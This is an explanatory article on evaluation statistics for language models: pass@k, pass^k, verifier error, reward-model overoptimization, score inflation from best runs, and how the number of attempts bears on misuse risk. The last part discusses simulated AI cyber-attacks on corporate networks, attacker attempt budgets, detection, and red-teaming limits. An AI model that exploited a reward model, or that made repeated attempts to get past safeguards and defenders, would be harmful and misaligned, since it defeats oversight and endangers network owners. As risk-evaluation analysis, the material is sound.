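If the user knows how hard the problem is, the best number of attempts is either zero or as many as the user can run. Each accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, so it is worth a/s − C × (1 − a/s) on average, where C is the penalty for a wrong answer. This value doesn't change with N, so its sign determines which of the two is best. With the verifier from the table, the problem with a 20% success rate is worth trying if the penalty is less than about 2.4 times the value of a correct answer. For the problem with a 1% success rate, the penalty has to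 be below a tenth of that value.

Users rarely know how hard a problem is, and each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The table shows what these figures imply for each attempt if the tests rejected all the earlier ones.

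| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, the user should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to produce an accepted wrong program than a correct one. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is ten times the benefit, the user should not use the model at all. These numbers ignore the cost of computing, so the best number of attempts could be lower.

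The experiments gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues made 200 attempts per HumanEval task with several models, shuffled the attempts 1,000 times, and calculated the average reward for stopping after each number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. It varied a lot at lower penalties, and could be much higher for Code Llama and for Cohere's Command models, whose share of accepted programs that were wrong rose more slowly. The researchers could not explain this difference.

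The four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure of five attempts is weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning still applies. Someone who has a model retry until the tests pass should stop after fewer attempts when the tests are weak and errors do serious harm.

### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give each attempt a score instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the user takes the attempt with the highest score. A given attempt is correct with probability p. If its score is Y, and H(Y) is the probability that another attempt scores lower, it beats all N − 1 others with probability H(Y)^(N − 1). Any of the N attempts could be the winner, so the chance that the winner is correct is

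N × p × the average of H(Y)^(N − 1) over correct attempts

provided that scores never tie. As N grows, the winner comes from higher and higher up the range of scores. Success then approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring attempts, which can be better or worse than among attempts that merely pass a threshold.

The usual measure of such a verifier is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for one verifier, based on 105,840 attempts at 210 questions, and describes the score as reliable for selection.

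That is less impressive than it sounds, because in best-of-n a correct attempt has to outscore every wrong one. Suppose 16 attempts include a single correct one, and the scores of correct and wrong attempts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.81, the correct attempt gets the highest score about a third of the time. Picking at random would find it 6% of the time.

Pooling attempts from many questions can also make the AUROC too high, because a verifier can do well just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy questions. Best-of-n compares only attempts at the same question. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 across all issues and 0.75 within each issue. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) also reports AUROC, but its main measure of selection is best-of-n accuracy. Best-of-n accuracy is the better choice because it directly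 measures how often the verifier picks a correct answer.

A verifier that works well on one subject can also do poorly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a 2025 system that combines the ratings of many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On the graduate science questions in GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge.

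### Too much selection against a reward model

Essays, advice and other open-ended writing often have no right answer to check against. Best-of-n then relies on a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Picking the response with the highest predicted reward gives better responses at first, but with enough attempts the chosen responses can start to get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then used them to pick the best of n responses. As n grew, the smaller models' scores for the chosen responses kept rising, while the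 6-billion-parameter model's scores rose and then fell.

The true score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the selection shifts the responses away from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n, d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from 1.2 at ten attempts to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

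The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 attempts. By 60,000 attempts, a third of the peak gain has disappeared. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores.

Part of the explanation is that the highest-scoring response is good, overrated or both. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality, and errors and quality both follow bell curves, the winner is less good than its score suggests, but choosing from more responses still improves it on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone could not make the true score fall. That requires something else, such as a reward model that is especially unreliable on the unusual responses that get selected from very large samples.

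Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the limit depends on the data. Their result is that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is d², the amount of selection. Once K exceeds log M, further selection has nothing reliable to work with. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the possible improvement grows by only about 41%.

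They tested this on 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In both studies, the "truth" was another model's score, which is more consistent than human opinion. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but not about where it would peak with real users.

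### Judges that share mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judge models can make up for the unreliability of a single judge if their mistakes are independent. If each of nine judges has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, independently of the others, a majority accepts it only about 10% of the time. But if the same 30% of wrong answers look right to every judge, the majority also accepts 30%, the same as a single judge.

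Real judges can be close to the second case. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. Taking the majority verdict of nine such calls raised these rates to 53.4% and 95.5%.

A majority vote among more judges raises the ceiling a/s if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers, and lowers it if the factor is smaller. In the MATH-500 data, acceptance rose by 2.6% for correct answers and 5.2% for wrong ones. Using nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

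The same judges were more useful on GPQA, where the majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones than a single judge. This raised best-of-n accuracy by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64. A small test on questions with known answers can show whether using nine judges helps before anyone runs nine times as many judgments.

### Better verifiers

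All these limits depend on the verifier's error rates, which researchers have been reducing. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) trained models to check solutions as well as produce them. On AIME 2024 problems, with eight or more attempts, weighting each vote by the model's own score beat plain majority voting and picking the highest-scoring solution. *Critique to Verify* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. It outperformed majority voting and other methods on five mathematics benchmarks, and still worked with 16 attempts per problem despite being trained on groups of eight.

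*T1* (2025) gives the verifier tools, which filter out incorrect solutions by small language models before the verifier chooses one. It also proves that, in a simple case where half of the attempts are correct, a verifier that recognizes more of the wrong ones always improves best-of-n with two or more attempts. The size of the improvement depends on how many mistakes the tools can detect.

Better tests can catch many more wrong programs. Li, Choi and colleagues generated extra tests for their contest problems and removed problems that still had too few tests. In samples of 50 apparently solved problems, the share where the tests accepted a wrong program fell from 62% to 4%. However, they confirmed the output for each new test input by running 30 correct solutions. Someone with a new problem has no correct solutions to run, so this method improves graders much more than verifiers.

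This progress is real, but most of the results come from small models on mathematics problems with known answers, and majority voting is a weak baseline because it leaves so many correct answers unused. The formula gives a more demanding test. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a verifier needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten of the answers it accepts to be correct, whereas the MATH-500 judges accepted about half of all wrong answers.

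Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, show that a trained verifier can miss most of the possible gain from repeated sampling. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, solved 24.2% of 441 hard geometry problems on an average attempt, and its pass@16 was 68.9%. Combining a vote with scores from a verifier trained on 31,701 labeled attempts raised accuracy to 38.0%, less than a third of the way to pass@16. Accuracy was especially low when only one or two of the 16 attempts had the right answer, which is when a verifier would be most valuable.

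They also checked whether the attempts with right answers had sound reasoning. For each of 195 problems with at least one right answer, they gave GPT-5.4 one such attempt without revealing that the answer was right. GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning to be supported in only 12 cases and refuted it in 181. The study also judged attempts with wrong answers. A second model or a person reviewed 54 of all the verdicts and agreed with 53. The audit used specially selected attempts from an early group of problems, so it doesn't give a rate for the whole benchmark. But it shows that a verifier trained to predict right answers can be unsuitable for someone who needs a valid proof, and that pass@16 can greatly overstate a model's success at producing one.

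## Typical performance and success on every attempt

Without a verifier, a user has to accept whatever the model produces, so the model's typical performance matters more than its best. "Typical" can mean the average attempt, the usual result on one task, or what the model can do every time.

Pass@1 measures the average attempt, so it can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. On the invented four-problem benchmark, pass@1 is 37.5%, but the model solves problem A on 90% of attempts and never solves problem D. A is the only problem it solves on more than half of attempts. Someone whose work consists of problems like A would find the model much better than its average score, while someone with problems like D would find it useless.

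The average also depends on the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The agent averages 35% if the harder task comes up three times out of four, and 65% if the easier one does.

The same paper separates differences between problems from luck between attempts. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the result of one attempt at a random problem from the invented benchmark has a variance of 0.234. The variance of the four success rates contributes 0.112 of this, and luck, measured by the average of p(1 − p), contributes the other 0.122. A little under half of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing which problem the model will get.

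### Measuring success on every attempt

Yao and colleagues designed pass^k to measure how reliably an agent succeeds in τ-bench, where it must follow a company's rules while helping a customer played by a language model. Software then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. The simulated customer can phrase the same request differently each time, so repeated attempts also test whether the agent can handle different wording.

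The unbiased estimate of pass^k, C(c, k)/C(n, k), is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only correct ones. Like the pass@k estimate, it is very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld (2026)*, a framework for testing agents with simulated users, describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time. Ten trials of that agent would give an estimate of 0 about 32% of the time, 2.2% about 30% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time and 100% about 11% of the time. These estimates average 16.8%, so the formula is accurate when averaged over many tasks, but it is unreliable for a single task unless n is much larger than k.

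Li and colleagues used the biased shortcut, (c/n)^k, for the pass^20 scores in their simulated business tasks. With this shortcut, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 36% of a success, although one attempt failed. They report a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model succeeded on all 20 attempts at only 44 of the 507 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 8.7%. Their pass^20 scores for other models, including the 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B, are probably somewhat too high as well.

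### Dependable problems stay dependable

Raising a benchmark's average success rate to the power k produces a much larger error. For the invented benchmark, 0.375^10 is about 0.005%, while the true pass^10 is 8.7%. The shortcut applies the average rate of 37.5% to every problem, even A, which the model usually solves.

Pass^k, the average of p^k over the problems, is at least pass@1 raised to the power k, by Jensen's inequality, and at most pass@1, since p^k is never more than p. It can be anywhere between these limits, depending on how the successes are spread over the problems.

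Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row (pass^3). This is right for a single task, or for an agent with the same success rate on every task. But an agent that always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75%, and its pass^3 is 75%. The guide notes that each task has its own success rate, but says that pass^k falls to 0% by k = 10. Even at 75% on every task, pass^10 would be 5.6%. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, which can be well above zero.

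Real agents' results are often far from the shortcut's prediction. The table includes a result from *E-Bench (2026)*, which tests agents on multi-step tasks in software products.

| Agent | Source | k | Pass@1 | Average rate to the power k | Reported pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yao and colleagues (retail tasks) | 8 | 61% | 1.9% | about 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Li and colleagues | 20 | 58.31% | 0.002% | 46.89% |
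| Kimi-K3 | *E-Bench* | 3 | 73.79% | 40.2% | 58.82% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 in the business tasks but second on pass^20, because it solved many of the tasks almost every time. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 on the same tasks, 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%, which means it could solve nearly all of them at least once but far fewer reliably.

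### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures dependable success on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

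The main score is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right when it makes four attempts at each of the four questions in a family. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 estimates. Each estimate is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where c is the number of correct attempts among the six recorded for that question. A single failure in a family's 24 recorded attempts lowers the score from 100% to 33%.

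| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

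The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the family score. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

The family score requires success across variants as well as repeats, and for the best model the variants matter more. GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops by 0.3 points when it must answer the same question correctly four times instead of once, and by another 5.1 points when it must answer all four questions in the family correctly. A model can be consistent and still fail a whole family, because it may give the same wrong answer to one variant every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

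This weakens the study's conclusion that a lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these questions. Kelly and colleagues point out that the top models get at least one of 16 attempts right in almost every family, but a model can do that by answering only the easiest of the family's four questions. Judging by its pass@4, GPT-6.2 Astra would still fail all four attempts at about 2% of individual questions.

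The distribution of failures supports their conclusion better. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill would usually fail the other three as well. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question had 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three combined.

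Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, although images appear in 58% of the questions. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, although a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

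The questions are easy for people but not a representative sample of everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it during development. Most of the 18 models came out after that, so the selection probably affected them less. People answered the original questions in the final set correctly 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' pass@1 on the whole benchmark. Nobody tested whether a person would get all 16 attempts right. The results therefore show that leading models still fail some easy questions, but not that people are more reliable.

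### Agents on longer tasks

An agent can fail at any step of a task, so it has more chances to go wrong. In a blog post, Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and argues that people are unforgiving, because they want every step to work and don't accept an agent that works once in ten tries. He makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and nobody waiting for the result.

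*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and calculating accruals, and ran each task eight times. An attempt passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about 14 items. Claude Fable 5 had a pass@1 of 9.5%, a pass@8 of 20.1% and a pass^8 of 1.9%. On 93 of the tasks, every attempt by every model failed. The tasks are hard by design, chosen from a larger pool partly because three earlier models had done badly on them.

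A typical attempt was much better than you would guess from the pass rates. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the checklist items on average, so it usually did a good part of the work but rarely all of it. Whether such an attempt is useful depends on how hard it is for an accountant to find and fix what the model missed.

A different agent led on each way of scoring repeated attempts. Claude Fable 5 was best on pass@1, Muse Spark 1.1 on pass@8 (21.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on pass^8 (2.6%). The pass^8 scores show that all of these agents are undependable on this work, but they are too close to identify the most dependable one. The difference between 2.6% and 1.9% is about one task, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 0.6% to 5.2%.

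Wrongly rejecting a single attempt can lower pass^k, just as wrongly accepting one can raise pass@k. In Benchek and colleagues' checks, the judge model recognized 97.4% of the checklist items that an attempt had met. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly fail about 30% of perfect answers to a task with 14 items, and an agent that answered perfectly all eight times would get credit for all eight only about 5% of the time. Real errors are probably less independent, since a judge is likely to treat similar answers alike, but a very low pass^8 could still be partly due to judging errors.

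A game with fixed rules avoids this problem. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested 12 models on 119 Chinese chess endgames. Each position gave the model a forced checkmate, which it had to play out against a strong chess program. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, winning 22.1% of its games. It played each position three times, winning at least once in 46 positions (a pass@3 of 38.7%) and all three times in 7 (a pass^3 of 5.9%).

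If Gemini had had a 22.1% chance of winning on every position, its pass@3 would have been 52.7% and its pass^3 only 1.1%. The real scores are closer together because the wins were concentrated on some positions. On the 46 positions it won at least once, Gemini won 57% of its games. This figure overstates its success rate on the positions it can win, because it leaves out any that Gemini lost all three times through bad luck.

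The games also show that one good step is weak evidence of success on the whole task. Gemini opened with the chess program's preferred move in 45.1% of its games, about twice as often as it won. Across all 12 models, only 13.9% of games that began with the preferred move ended in a win.

### How much a single run can vary

The score from a single benchmark run is only an estimate of pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the standard deviation of each setup's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5.

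Chance alone can explain variation of this size. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score is √(average of p(1 − p) / number of tasks), where p is the model's success rate on a given task. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If its success rate had been the same on all 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its scores would have been 2.1 points, but the measured figure was 1.5. Tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails add little variation, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the score more stable.

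Individual attempts can still differ widely. In two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and fixed the bug. Across the runs compared, attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

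If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about nine runs of each agent. A 1-point difference requires about 36 runs of each, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. A 10-point difference can be clear from one run of each.

### Reporting the best run

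A developer who runs a benchmark several times and publishes only the highest score is reporting an undeclared best-of-n score. The developer uses the benchmark's own grader to select a whole run instead of an answer to each problem.

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of two runs will be, on average, 1.1 points above the true average, the best of five 2.3 points above, and the best of ten 3.1 points above. A developer whose model is no better than a rival's could therefore claim a lead of about 2 points by comparing the best of five runs of its own model with a single run of the rival's.

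Picking the best full run of a benchmark raises the score much less than picking the best attempt at each problem, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over a run. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and its best run out of ten scored 65.0%, while its pass@5 was 76.2%. A user with a good verifier could get close to 76.2%, but nobody can use the best run's extra 1.5 points, because its luck won't carry over to the next run.

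Trying several prompts and publishing the best result has a similar effect, except that some of the gain can be real. The gain is all luck if the prompts are equally good, but if one is better, a user who adopts it keeps the part of the gain that comes from the better prompt. A developer can separate luck from real improvement by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and reporting its average score on another. Running the chosen prompt again on the same problems removes the luck of the individual attempts, but the prompt may still suit those problems unusually well.

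Choosing among versions of a model can inflate scores in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private versions on the site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical. As with prompts, the highest-scoring version may be better than the others, but its score is likely to overstate the difference.

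## Which score supports a claim about risk

Most people who use a model want it to be right the first time. Someone who uses one to attack a computer network may be content with a single success after many failures. The argument for using pass@k to assess misuse has four premises:

1. The attacker needs only one success.
2. The attacker can make k attempts.
3. The attacker can recognize a success.
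4. A failed attempt costs the attacker little.

Suppose a model breaks into a network on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent and an attacker can make 30 of them, the chance of at least one break-in is 96%. A pass@1 of 10% would make the model look much less dangerous than it is.

### Three takeovers in ten attempts

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

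| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 30% | How often does a single attempt take over this network? |
| Pass@5 | 92% | How likely is an attacker with five attempts to take it over at least once? |
| Pass^2 | 7% | How likely are two attempts in a row to both succeed? |
| Average progress | 22 of 32 steps | How far does a typical attempt get? |

The percentages are the unbiased estimates. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 leave out all three successes, and 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes.

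The 92% is the most relevant figure for a claim about misuse, provided the attacker has five undisturbed attempts. The 7% matters mainly to someone who needs the model to work every time, such as a security firm that tests its clients' networks. Average progress matters if a skilled person is working with the model and can take over when it gets stuck.

With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%, so the true pass@5 on this network could be as low as 29% or above 99%. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That raises the estimated pass@5 to 100% and pass^2 to 33%. But if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results in ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes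 about a quarter of the time.

The choice of k matters much less for the newest models. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault.

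Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. Pass@2 would then be at least 95%, so a larger k could add little. The differences between the test and a real attack matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that the model's cyber safeguards were off and that a setup error gave it a head start.

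### When one success is enough

An attacker who wants to get into a particular network needs only one success. One success can be worth even more to someone looking for a flaw in a widely used program, because they can reuse a working exploit (a method of attack that uses the flaw) on other computers until the developer fixes the program. In such cases, the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the possible damage.

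Pass@1 is a better guide than pass@k to the harm from fraud that takes a small amount from each victim, because the fraudster's income depends on the share of attempts that work.

### Recognizing success in software and biology

An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack on software has worked. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from the target system, so success is unambiguous. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the institute's expert-level exercises.

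Pass@k suits the search for new software flaws especially well, because an attacker can work on a private copy of the program, where nobody else sees the failures. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits. Success is harder to recognize on a live network, where an attacker can see that a password worked but not whether a security team has noticed.

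A written answer in biology gives no such signal. Someone has to carry out the experiment, which takes materials, skill and often weeks. If it fails, the answer may have been wrong or the person may have made a mistake.

The number of experiments an attacker can run therefore limits them more than the number of answers they can generate. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some laboratory problem would work. At least one of 1,000 answers almost certainly would, but a person who can test only three, chosen at random, has a 14% chance of finding one. AlphaCode's n@k score drew the same distinction between programs written and programs submitted. An expert who can reject bad answers by reading them would do better than 14%, so the result depends on the person as well as the model.

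Even developers have few trustworthy answers to check a model's answers against. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not have seen them in training.

A model may be a poor judge of its own ideas. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it strong at literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and about which technical details mattered (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Asking such a model to pick its own best answer would recover only part of the gain from making many attempts.

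### Detection and account bans

Failed attempts have little consequence for an attacker only if nobody reacts to them. The institute notes that the simulated networks in its Mythos Preview test had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. In practice, a security team can shut out an attacker, and an AI company can ban an account.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the attacker's campaign. The attacker succeeds on attempt number i only after i − 1 failures that did not end it. Adding up these chances over k attempts gives

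p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

where r = (1 − p)(1 − d). As k grows, the chance of success approaches p / (p + d(1 − p)). This is below 100% whenever detection is possible, however many attempts the attacker can afford.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | p = 30%, five attempts | p = 30%, no limit | p = 1%, 100 attempts | p = 1%, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 100% | 63.4% | 100% |
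| 10% | 73.0% | 81.1% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Detection is most effective against attacks that rarely work. If one failed attempt in ten is detected and ends the campaign, an attacker who succeeds on 30% of attempts keeps most of the benefit of trying five times, while one who succeeds on 1% loses nearly all the benefit of trying 100 times.

The formula only holds if detection ends the attacker's attempts, and sometimes it doesn't. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can move on to another. A ban doesn't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

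These missing defenses help to explain why high scores may not lead to visible harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an argument from skeptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a benchmark score as a forecast of harm, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong, since nobody knows how many capable attackers tried or how often safeguards and security teams stopped them.

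### Attempts that fail together

Extra attempts at a task help only if the outcome can vary between attempts. If a model can always take over the same 30% of networks and can never take over the others, five attempts at one network are no better than one. The result on The Last Ones comes from a single network, so it cannot show how a model's successes are spread across different networks.

A shared obstacle can also hide what a model can do. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, so the institute warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The warning proved justified when the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete the simulation, according to The Decoder's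 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

### Matching k to an attacker

An evaluator should set k to the number of attempts the specified attacker could make. Money, time, the risk of detection and the effort of checking answers limit that number, and the tightest limit determines it. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, $1,000 would pay for 20 attempts, though slower runs would probably cost more. If an attacker has a laboratory but can run only three experiments, k should be three, however many answers the model writes.

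The budget has to include the length of each attempt. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. An attacker with a billion tokens could make ten attempts of that length or five attempts twice as long, and the five longer attempts might work better.

Evaluators should choose k before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could use the same ten attempts to support a headline score of either 30% or 92%. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and recommend reporting results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. They also note that the chance of getting past a model's safeguards depends on the number of attempts allowed. If nobody can agree on a realistic attacker, evaluators can report pass@k for several values of k and say which attacker each one describes.

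### Ten failures in ten tries

When a model fails all ten of its attempts, its estimated pass@k is zero for every k up to ten, but it may still be able to do the task. A model with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only success rates above 26%. At that rate, an attacker with five attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

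The limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, where n is the number of failures. For large n, it is about 3/n, so ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts that all fail.

The number of tests needed to clear a model grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose an evaluator wants to show, at 95% confidence, that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The largest acceptable p satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.9. Combining this with the equation above gives

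n = k × log(0.05) / log(0.9)

or about 28 failed tests for each attempt that the attacker can make. An attacker with 20 attempts would require 569 failures in a row. At $50 per test, the computing would cost about $28,000, which a large developer could easily afford, but it is far more testing than the ten or so runs in the institute's experiments. Even then, the result would apply only to that network and that way of running the model.

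### What a clean red-team result can prove

In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a test with no harmful responses supports a claim that the model's risk is low. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has a 95% chance of giving at least one harmful response in 299 prompts, so finding none in that many is good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

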